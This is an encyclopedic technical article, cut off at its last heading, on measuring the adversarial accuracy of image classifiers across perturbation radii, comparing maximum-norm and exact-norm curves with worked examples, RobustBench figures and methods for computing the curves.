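# Adversarial accuracy as a function of perturbation radius: maximum-norm and exact-norm curves

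## Background: perturbations, norms and accuracy at a single radius

Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an adversary may alter each input within a stated limit, called the perturbation radius ε. It is the usual measure of robustness in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, and most published figures are for image classifiers. Researchers often report it at one value of ε; computing it at many values gives a curve.

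A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. When the input is an image, x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that f classifies correctly. An adversary adds a perturbation δ, a list of numbers as long as x, so the classifier receives x + δ. If δ is within the size limit and f misclassifies x + δ, then x + δ is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding barely visible changes that made their networks misclassify every image they tried.

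The standard illustration of an adversarial perturbation is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Google's image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow et al. then used the fast gradient sign method to alter it. For each number in the image, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error (the sign of the gradient of the training cost), and moved it by 0.007 in that direction. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses a panda to explain the phenomenon.

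The direction of a perturbation affects accuracy much more than its size does. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Accuracy under random noise is therefore a poor guide to adversarial accuracy, which is measured under the worst perturbation within the limit.

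### Measuring the size of a change

A norm turns a perturbation into a single number, its size. Four are in common use, and they give different answers for the same perturbation. Take an image with only four numbers and the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0):

| Norm | Rule | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | count the entries that are not zero | 2 |
| ℓ1 | add up the absolute values | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
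| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | take the largest absolute value | 0.4 |

(Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling δ does not double the count, but the literature treats it as one.)

The gaps between these norms are much larger for real images. At a common ImageNet size, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, an image has 150,528 numbers. Changing each number by 0.007, as in the panda attack, gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.007, an ℓ2 norm of about 2.7, an ℓ1 norm of about 1,054 and an ℓ0 norm of 150,528, the maximum for an image of this size.

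Goodfellow and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why the attack works. Suppose a classifier, or one unit inside it, computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. An adversary who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. This increase grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

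The choice of norm also affects how a perturbation looks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, reports that attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits usually change every pixel slightly, which resembles a faint blur. Attacks under an ℓ1 limit tend to change a few pixels by a large amount, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise.

### The ball, the sphere and the limits on pixel values

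For a given norm, the ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The sphere of radius ε is the ball's surface, the set with ‖x′ − x‖ = ε. For an image of two pixels, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on its corner. The matching spheres are the outlines of these shapes. An adversary may be allowed to choose any input in the ball or only inputs on the sphere, and the two cases give different accuracy curves.

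The term "maximum norm" can mean two things. In *Proper Measure for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim and Malde (2020) call ε the "maximum perturbation norm" when the adversary may use any change of norm up to ε. Here "maximum" describes the bound, and the norm can be ℓ1, ℓ2 or any other, so the constraint is a ball in the chosen norm. But "max norm" is also an old name for ℓ∞, and Goodfellow and colleagues use it that way.

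Some points in the ball are not possible images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01, however large ε is. Most attacks on images therefore also require every entry of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1. Biggio and Roli point out that setting both the lower and upper limits of a background pixel to its original value prevents the adversary from changing it. Other kinds of input have different limits. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Because removing an object from a PDF can easily corrupt the file, they allowed the adversary to add keywords but not delete them.

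The value of a radius also depends on the pixel scale. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The panda attack's radius of 0.007 is also one 8-bit step, but on the scale GoogLeNet uses after converting pixels to real numbers. Comparing the two figures directly would make the panda attack look nearly twice as strong as it was.

The norm, the radius and the pixel limits define what the adversary may do to an input. A threat model also specifies the adversary's goal and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box adversary knows everything about the classifier, including its trained weights. A black-box adversary can only submit inputs and observe outputs, although Biggio and Roli remark that even this adversary knows roughly what the system is for and what kind of data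 it was trained on. An adversary with intermediate knowledge trains a substitute classifier on similar data, attacks it, and hopes the same perturbed inputs also fool the original classifier.

### Accuracy at one radius

Let Δ be the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, and let the test set hold N inputs xᵢ with true classes yᵢ. Adversarial accuracy is then

(1/N) × the number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ.

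An input counts as an error if the classifier gets it wrong under any perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ. When Δ is a ball, it contains δ = 0, so an input that the classifier gets wrong without perturbation counts as an error at every radius. Adversarial accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Adversarial accuracy can be far below clean accuracy. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each image has four pixels and contains one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. All pixels are also brighter by 0.05 in the first class and darker by 0.05 in the second. A classifier that only sums the pixels gets every clean image right while ignoring the direction of the line. Shifting all four pixels by 0.05, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, is enough to cancel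 an image's brightness offset. The classifier's adversarial accuracy is therefore 100% at ℓ2 radii below 0.1 and 0% at radii above it.

The worst perturbation is easy to find for linear classifiers like this one. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression under an ℓ∞ limit. Their logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed at ε = 0.25, so its adversarial accuracy at that radius was 1%.

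This is not possible for deep networks. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. If each may move by up to eight steps in either direction, the ball holds 17 to the power 3,072 different 8-bit images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. A general shortcut is also unlikely to exist. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that the exact calculation is NP-hard for ℓp balls, even for a single-layer network.

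Researchers therefore run attacks, which are programs that search the allowed set for a perturbation that works. Most attacks follow the gradient. The most common kind, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps towards higher error and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. A successful attack proves that a working perturbation exists, but an attack can also miss one, so the share of inputs that survive is an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the same caution about their own measurements in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Certification methods give a lower bound, often a loose one, by proving for some inputs that no allowed perturbation works.

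### Reference radii and the RobustBench leaderboard

Most published results use a few customary radii, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, these are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier work, where they were meant to be small enough that no change within the ball would alter an image's true class. They consider robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient.

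The two CIFAR-10 radii allow quite different perturbations. Under the ℓ∞ limit, every number in the image may change by eight 8-bit steps. If all of them do, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 radius. Under the ℓ2 limit, the adversary can change a single number by half its range, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, or change every number equally by slightly more than two steps. Neither ball contains the other, and a score in one norm does not convert into a score in the other.

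RobustBench, founded by Croce and colleagues, ranks classifiers by adversarial accuracy at one fixed radius for each dataset and norm. The adversary is white-box and may use any perturbation with norm up to that radius. The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of projected gradient descent with adaptive step sizes, a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. If another attack yields a lower accuracy, the leaderboard also lists that figure and ranks the classifier by it.

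In April 2026, the top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ was one trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an adversarial accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. It classified 9,368 of 10,000 images correctly before the attack, and AutoAttack made it misclassify 1,997 of those. The bottom network, which had ordinary training, had a higher clean accuracy of 94.78% but an adversarial accuracy of 0.0%.

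Two other entries show how reliable such numbers are. The second-place network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced the figure to 73.10%. A network much lower in the ranking, built for certification, has a proved accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%. The true value lies between those two, so it is known to within half a percentage point. That precision came with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

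### From one radius to a curve

Plots of performance against attack strength are older than the work on deep networks. They come from computer security, in particular from a group at the University of Cagliari. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017; first published in a journal in 2014) studied spam filters. Their adversary could insert innocent words into a spam email or disguise suspicious ones, changing at most n_max words per email. This is an ℓ0 limit, since each feature records only whether a word is present. The filters were linear, so the best attack was simple to compute. It changed the words with the largest weights first. They plotted a score for detection at low false-alarm rates against n_max. At n_max = 0, the ordinary test without an adversary, all eight filters did about equally well. The score reached zero, with every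 spam email getting through, somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, depending on the filter.

Biggio and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for PDF malware, with the share of missed malicious files on the vertical axis and the maximum number of added keywords on the horizontal one. Adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. In their survey, Biggio and Roli call such plots security evaluation curves and recommend them for image classifiers too, with the maximum perturbation size on the horizontal axis. For any ε of interest, someone who relies on a classifier can use the curve to make a statement of the form "if the change is no larger than ε, performance drops by no more than δ", where their δ is a loss of performance, not a perturbation. If the curve comes from empirical attacks, a stronger attack could cause a larger drop than the statement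 allows.

Leaderboards, by contrast, settled on single radii. Scionis, Melis and colleagues, who include several of the same Cagliari researchers, object in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) that robustness is "a function, not a point", and that rankings can change with the radius. The 73.71% at the top of the CIFAR-10 table is a network's accuracy at 8/255, and does not give its accuracy at 4/255, 16/255 or any other radius.

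## Choosing the constraint: at most ε or exactly ε

For each radius ε on the curve, the maximum-norm constraint allows any perturbation in the ball of radius ε, as RobustBench does, while the exact-norm constraint allows only perturbations on the sphere. The August 2020 version of *Proper Measure for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim and Malde) defines and compares both curves. A later version of the preprint, *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020), uses only balls in its standard definition.

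### The two definitions

Kim and Malde start from a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits the true class. For each input x, they take the allowed point x* where the loss is highest, and count the input as correct if the classifier still gives the true class at x*. The two curves differ only in which points the adversary may choose from:

- a_max(ε) is the share of inputs still correct at x*, where x* has the highest loss among all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
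- a_exact(ε) is the same share, where x* has the highest loss among all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ = ε.

Checking whether the classifier is wrong at any allowed point is usually easier than using the loss. The two approaches give the same result with two classes and the usual losses, but may differ with three or more classes.

Let E(x) be the set of norms at which some change makes the classifier wrong on x. If E(x) = [1, 2], for example, the adversary can break x with a change of norm 1, 1.5 or 2, but no change of norm 0.9 or 2.1 will do it. If the classifier is wrong on the unaltered input, E(x) contains 0. The definitions become:

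- a_max(ε) is the share of inputs with no element of E(x) in [0, ε].
- a_exact(ε) is the share of inputs for which ε is not in E(x).

The maximum-norm curve depends only on where E(x) begins, which is the minimum adversarial distance r(x). The value a_max(ε) is the share of inputs with r(x) > ε, though inputs with r(x) = ε may also count. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) describe the curve as the distribution of shortest distances from the inputs to the decision boundaries, where the classifier's answer changes. The exact-norm curve depends on all of E(x), including any gaps.

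### What follows from the definitions

At ε = 0 both curves equal clean accuracy. As ε grows, the interval [0, ε] only gains points, so an input that fails at one ε also fails at every larger ε. The maximum-norm curve therefore never rises and never exceeds clean accuracy.

The exact-norm curve can rise as ε grows, and it can exceed clean accuracy. An input with E(x) = [1, 2] fails at ε = 1.5 and counts as correct again at ε = 2.5. If the classifier is wrong on an unaltered input but right at every point at distance 0.5 from it, that input lowers clean accuracy but not a_exact(0.5), because the adversary must perturb it by exactly 0.5.

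If no change of norm up to ε breaks an input, then no change of norm exactly t breaks it either, for any t up to ε. So every input that counts towards a_max(ε) also counts towards a_exact(t), and

a_max(ε) ≤ the lowest value of a_exact(t) for t between 0 and ε.

It would be convenient if the two sides were always equal, since one could then get the maximum-norm curve from a plot of the exact-norm curve by taking the lowest value so far. Two inputs are enough to show that they are not. Let E(x) be [1, 2] for one input and [3, 4] for the other:

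| ε | a_exact(ε) | lowest a_exact so far | a_max(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

No single norm breaks both inputs, so the exact-norm curve never falls below 1/2. But an adversary with a budget of 3.5 can break both by using a change of norm 1.5 on one input and 3.5 on the other. The lowest exact-norm accuracy up to ε comes from applying one norm to the whole test set, while the ball allows a different norm for each input. Computing a_max from exact-norm results therefore requires knowing which inputs failed at each norm, not just how many.

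Limits on pixel values can also make the exact-norm curve rise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no change can have an ℓ∞ norm above 1. At larger radii the sphere contains no valid image, so the adversary has no permitted move and every input counts as correct, even those the classifier gets wrong without any change. For some images this happens at a smaller radius. A uniform grey image with every value at 0.5, for example, has no valid change of ℓ∞ norm above 0.5. The maximum-norm curve instead goes flat once the ball covers every valid image. These limits don't matter at 8/255, but they affect exact-norm plots that extend to much larger radii.

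### Three classifiers on a line

Kim and Malde compare the two constraints on an example in which each input is a single number. Half the inputs are spread evenly over [−2, −1) and the other half over [1, 2). Call the two classes "left" and "right". Three classifiers all have a clean accuracy of 100%:

- f1 answers "right" from 1 upwards and "left" below 1.
- f2 answers "right" from 0 upwards, "left" from −4 up to 0, and "right" again below −4.
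- f3 answers "right" from 0 upwards and "left" below 0.

On a line, the sphere of radius ε around x is two points, x − ε and x + ε, so E(x) is easy to work out by hand.

With f3, an input fails once the adversary can move it across 0, and any larger change in the same direction also works. E(x) therefore starts at the input's distance from 0 and extends to infinity. The inputs' distances from 0 are spread evenly between 1 and 2, so both curves stay at 1 up to ε = 1, then fall as 2 − ε to 0 at ε = 2.

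The boundary of f1 is at the edge of the right-hand data. Right-class inputs lie between 0 and 1 from it, and left-class inputs between 2 and 3. Again, once a change moves an input across the boundary, any larger change in the same direction does too, so the maximum-norm and exact-norm curves are the same. They fall as 1 − ε/2 until ε = 1, stay at 1/2 until ε = 2, then fall as (3 − ε)/2 and reach 0 at ε = 3.

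f2 treats left-class inputs just as f3 does. Its extra region below −4 is at least 2 away from all of them, and the adversary can already break them by crossing 0. Right-class inputs are different. Take x = 1.5. A change of 1.6 can take it to −0.1, where f2 answers "left", and changes up to 5.5 also work. But a change of exactly 5.6 must end at either −4.1 or 7.1, and f2 answers "right" at both. In general, E(x) for a right-class input runs from x to x + 4 and then stops. Under the exact-norm constraint, these inputs begin to count as correct again at ε = 5, and by ε = 6 all of them do.

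| ε | f1, both curves | f3, both curves | f2, a_max | f2, a_exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The exact-norm accuracy of f2 stays at 1/2 for good. At ε = 1,000,000 it is still 50%.

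Kim and Malde consider f3 the better classifier because it gives every point the class of the nearest data. f2 does the same except below −4, where it labels points "right" although the nearest data are left-class. Their maximum-norm curves are identical at every radius, because only the nearest failure counts and the boundary at −4 is never the nearest.

The exact norm does separate them, but it ranks f2 higher because of points such as −4.1, which the adversary reached from 1.5. The point −4.1 is 2.1 from the nearest left-class data and 5.1 from the nearest right-class data. If its true class is "left", f2 is wrong there, and a_exact counts the mistake as a success.

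Both definitions assume that an input keeps its class however far the adversary moves it, which is hard to believe for a change of 5.6 in data only 4 units wide. Kim and Malde's measure, genuine adversarial accuracy, drops that assumption. Under the assumption, the maximum-norm tie is correct for someone who only wants to know whether an attack can succeed, because an adversary allowed changes of up to 2 can make both f2 and f3 misclassify every input. The exact-norm result is harder to defend as a measure of security, because an adversary who can make a change of 6 can usually make a change of 2.

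### When the two curves agree

The gap a_exact(ε) − a_max(ε) is the share of inputs that the adversary can make the model misclassify with a perturbation of norm less than ε but not with one of norm exactly ε. The curves agree at ε when there are no such inputs.

The two constraints agree at x if the nearest connected piece of the error region, the set of points where the classifier is wrong, extends to distance ε or beyond. Distance from x varies continuously within this piece, so the piece contains points at every distance from r(x) up to ε. The adversary can therefore also break x at exactly ε.

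The two curves differ on an input only if the classifier is right everywhere on the sphere of radius ε and wrong somewhere inside it. This is easy in one dimension, where the sphere has only two points. For a CIFAR-10 image, the classifier must be right at distance ε in every direction of a 3,072-dimensional space.

The ℓ∞ norm makes it even harder for an image to survive the exact-norm test when a smaller change already fools the model. A change has an ℓ∞ norm of exactly ε if at least one number in the image moves by ε in either direction and none moves further. Suppose a change of norm 5/255 makes the model misclassify an image, and the radius is 8/255. The adversary can move any one of the 3,072 numbers by 8/255 instead and leave the rest of the change as it was, which gives up to 6,144 variants of the attack. The image survives the exact-norm test only if all of these variants and every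 other change of norm 8/255 fail.

In the ℓ2 norm the adversary has to add a little more. It can extend a perturbation of norm 0.4 to norm 0.5 by adding a perpendicular change of norm 0.3, since 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5². Spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, this changes each value by about 1.4 steps on the 8-bit scale. A pocket would have to be very narrow for every such addition to undo the error.

The curves provably agree for some simple classifiers. The error region of a linear classifier is a half-space, or a union of half-spaces when there are more than two classes, so if a perturbation smaller than ε causes an error, some perturbation of size exactly ε does too. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) covers networks with one layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It proves that the sphere contains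 a worst perturbation if the input's norm is at least ε or the network has fewer units than the input has dimensions. Otherwise, the adversary may do best by cancelling the input entirely. This exception hardly matters for images, since a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 27.7 and the customary radius is 0.5. But the theorem ignores pixel limits, and modern networks have many layers.

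Some researchers switch to the sphere for convenience. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) consider only perturbations that use the whole budget, arguing that strong attacks nearly always do so. In ℓ∞ they keep only the corners of the cube, where every input value changes by exactly ε. The corners are a small part of the ℓ∞ sphere, which also includes the faces and edges, so accuracy against the corners can be higher than a_exact. Their argument shows that large perturbations are usually effective, but not that an input that survives them would also survive every smaller one.

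### The shape of error regions in trained networks

There is only indirect evidence of how often trained networks have closed-off pockets of error, because none of the relevant studies plotted both the maximum-norm and exact-norm curves for the same network.

Several of them ask whether the region a network assigns to a class is connected. If it is, and the wrong class nearest to x also has an ordinary image at distance D from x, the adversary can break x at every norm from r(x) to D. D is probably larger than the radii in common use, because Kim and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that these radii are small enough to keep images of different classes separate.

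*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) tested connectedness with a path-finding algorithm. Given two images that a network assigns to the same class, the algorithm tries the straight line between them. If the line leaves the region for that class, the algorithm moves the midpoint back into the region and builds a bent path. According to *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018), these experiments on ImageNet networks found continuous paths between images of the same predicted class.

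*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined every pair of correctly classified ship images in a test set. For 89% of the pairs, the straight line between the two images stayed inside the network's "ship" region, and chains of such lines connected the rest. The paper calls the region star-shaped, which requires a point whose straight line to every other point in the region stays inside it. The results do not establish that such a point exists, but they show that all these images lie in one connected piece of the region.

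*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, every decision region is connected if no hidden layer is wider than the input. The conditions include an activation function that always increases and can take any real value, which rules out ReLU. Image networks also tend to be too wide for the theorem to apply. For example, a small network for 32 by 32 colour images with 64 channels in its first layer has 65,536 units in that layer and only 3,072 inputs.

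All the experiments on connectedness start from ordinary images, so they would miss an isolated region that contains adversarial examples but no ordinary images. Such a region would make the two curves differ.

A more recent experiment has a similar gap. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of the same predicted class into a closed loop within the class region, then tried to fill the loop with a surface that also stayed within the region. They succeeded for all 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers, at a resolution of half an 8-bit step per pixel. As a control, they tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It left the loop unfilled when the hole's radius was at least as large as the resolution, but missed holes with a radius of half the resolution or less.

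The result does not rule out closed-off pockets of error, because loops detect a different kind of hole. A loop of string around a pillar that runs from floor to ceiling cannot shrink to a point, but a loop around a ball hanging in the middle of a room can always slip off and shrink. A closed-off pocket is like the ball. Swaminathan and Akgün found no holes of the pillar kind, so there could still be any number of pockets.

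Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, made measurements that are closer to what is needed. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, for both ordinary networks and those with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples).

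The classifier is wrong just across the boundary, so if the boundary is one continuous surface around x, and its distance from x rises gradually from r(x) to some larger value R, there are errors at every norm between r(x) and R. The curves can then differ on that input only at radii beyond R. The sample is small, though, and Paiton and colleagues had to discard directions in which the boundary lay outside the pixel limits, in some cases more than half. They also measured only the distance to the boundary, not how far the errors extend behind it.

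*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) plots class scores as a perturbation in a fixed direction grows. It argues on geometric grounds that, in directions where the boundary curves towards the image, larger steps should push the image further into the new class. If so, the misclassified region extends well past the boundary, at least in those directions.

Together, these results make a visible gap between the curves unlikely at the customary radii, especially in ℓ∞. The studies provide no such evidence for much larger radii, where a network could still behave like f2, with the original class reappearing far from the data.

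### A wrong answer or a changed answer

A separate choice is what counts as a failure. So far an input has failed when the classifier gives a wrong answer. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define two losses for the ball of radius ε:

- The adversarial loss is the probability that some x′ in the ball has f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true class.
- The margin loss is the probability that some x′ in the ball has f(x′) ≠ f(x), so that the answer changes, whether or not it was right to begin with.

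They plot these losses against ε, so their curves show error and rise where an accuracy curve would fall. The adversarial loss is 1 − a_max(ε). At ε = 0 it equals the ordinary error rate, while the margin loss is always zero there. Risse and colleagues also plot error. In such plots, an attack's result is a lower bound on the true error instead of an upper bound on the true accuracy.

The two losses differ only on inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The adversarial loss counts such an input at every radius, while the margin loss counts it only when the radius is large enough for the adversary to change the prediction. The margin loss therefore never exceeds the adversarial loss, and the gap between them is at most the clean error rate.

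Measuring changed answers can make a poor classifier look good. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat never changes its answer, so its margin loss is zero at every radius, while its accuracy is 10%. Göpfert and colleagues plot a less extreme case from earlier work, in which the classifier uses only the first number of the input, which is either 1 or −1 and matches the true class with probability p. Every input is exactly 1 away from the boundary, so for ε below 1 the margin loss is zero, but the adversarial loss is 1 − p. With p = 0.7, the classifier would be wrong on 30% of inputs before any attack.

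*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits adversarial error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any change. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that the adversary can push across the decision boundary. For the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, natural error is 6.32% and boundary error under AutoAttack is 19.97%, so adversarial error is 26.29% and adversarial accuracy is 73.71%. The network's margin loss under the same attack would be between 19.97% and 26.29%, depending on how many of the 632 images it already gets wrong can be made to change class.

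Some papers use both versions, so it is worth checking which one applies. Olivier and Raj introduce worst-case accuracy with the true class y, but when they restate adversarial accuracy for their own measure, they compare the new answer with f(x).

### Any mistake or the point of highest loss

The last choice concerns the x* in Kim and Malde's definitions, which test whether the classifier is right at the point of highest loss. E(x) depends on whether the classifier is right at every allowed point. An input that passes the second test always passes the first, but an input can pass the first and fail the second.

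The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The loss is therefore highest where p is lowest. With two classes, the classifier is wrong whenever p is below 1/2. If it is wrong anywhere, it is also wrong where p is lowest, so the two definitions agree. This argument applies to the example with f1, f2 and f3.

With three classes they can disagree. Suppose the adversary can choose between two points:

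| | True class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | right |
| Second point | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | wrong |

The first point has the higher loss, so the input counts as correct under the highest-loss definition, but the adversary can fool the classifier by choosing the second point.

With more classes, the cross-entropy of a correct prediction can exceed that of a wrong one by a larger margin. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that with K classes, the true class can have the highest probability even when that probability is barely above 1/K. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such a correct prediction has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. A wrong prediction can have a cross-entropy of only about 0.7, if the true class has a probability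 just under 1/2 and one other class has a slightly higher one.

They also give an example with a specific classifier and radius, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats. An input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the scores of the three classes are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier correctly predicts the first class. The adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. Within that budget, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The true class has a probability of only about 0.38 there, but the prediction is still correct. At about (0.57, −0.43), the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts the third class, even though the true class has a higher probability of about 0.40. Both perturbations have a norm of exactly 0.8, so the problem affects the exact-norm curve as much as the maximum-norm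 curve.

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) treats this mismatch as one source of error in robustness measurements. The mismatch always makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

The highest-loss definition can also make accuracy rise with ε, even on a maximum-norm curve. Suppose the ball of radius 1 contains the second point in the table but not the first, and the ball of radius 2 contains both. If no other point in either ball has a higher loss, the input fails at radius 1 and passes at radius 2. When Kim and colleagues prove that their later measure never increases with ε, they assume that a classifier that is wrong at any allowed point is also wrong at the point of highest loss. This is true for two classes, but not in general for cross-entropy with more than two.

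The mismatch disappears if the loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true class's score, which is positive when a wrong class is ahead. Robey and colleagues prove that if the maximum of this loss over the ball is positive, the point where it occurs is an adversarial example, and otherwise the ball contains none. The same reasoning works on the sphere, so with this loss Kim and Malde's definitions and the ones based on E(x) give the same two curves for any number of classes.

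## Computing the curve

Drawing the maximum-norm curve requires knowing whether each input's minimum adversarial distance, r(x), lies within each radius on the plot. Finding r(x) exactly is impractical for a large network, but attacks can estimate it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to turn an attack into a curve: run a fixed-radius attack at every radius on a grid, use a fixed-radius attack in a binary search for each input, or run a minimum-norm attack once and count how many of the distances it finds lie within each radius.

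### A fixed-radius attack on a grid

A fixed-radius attack takes an input and a radius and reports whether it found a misclassified point in the ball. To compute a curve, one runs the attack on every input at every radius on the grid and plots the share of inputs on which it fails at each radius. The step size should grow with the radius, because a step size that suits 8/255 would be too coarse at 1/255 and might not reach the edge of the ball at 64/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents curves for 16 defended and undefended image classifiers. One of its attacks, a version of projected gradient descent without a random start, took 20 steps of 0.15ε each in white-box tests, according to the appendix. The steps add up to 3ε, enough to cross the ball from one side to the other at any radius.

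Twenty steps is not many. Carlini and colleagues say that at 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, and black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Curves from short runs are therefore likely to overstate adversarial accuracy.

Running the attack at every radius multiplies the computation by the number of radii, but an input broken at one radius counts as broken at every larger radius and needs no further runs. This also stops the measured curve from rising where the attack would have failed at a larger radius.

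AutoAttack is a fixed-radius evaluation. Its two versions of projected gradient descent differ in the loss they increase. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio,

−(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged but changes the cross-entropy. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero when the scores of a correctly classified input become very large, which leaves the attack without a direction to follow. AutoAttack's other two parts are FAB, which Croce and Hein introduce in the same paper, and Square, a black-box attack.

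AutoAttack stops working on an image once any of its attacks succeeds, so it needs the most computation on robust networks. Scionis and colleagues count queries, each a forward or backward pass through the network. At 8/255, AutoAttack needed 192 queries per image for a network it fooled on every image, and 6,691 for one that kept 67.8% accuracy. A curve with ten radii needs up to ten such evaluations. The grid makes most sense when only a few radii matter, or when the best available attack only works at a fixed radius.

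### Binary search on the radius

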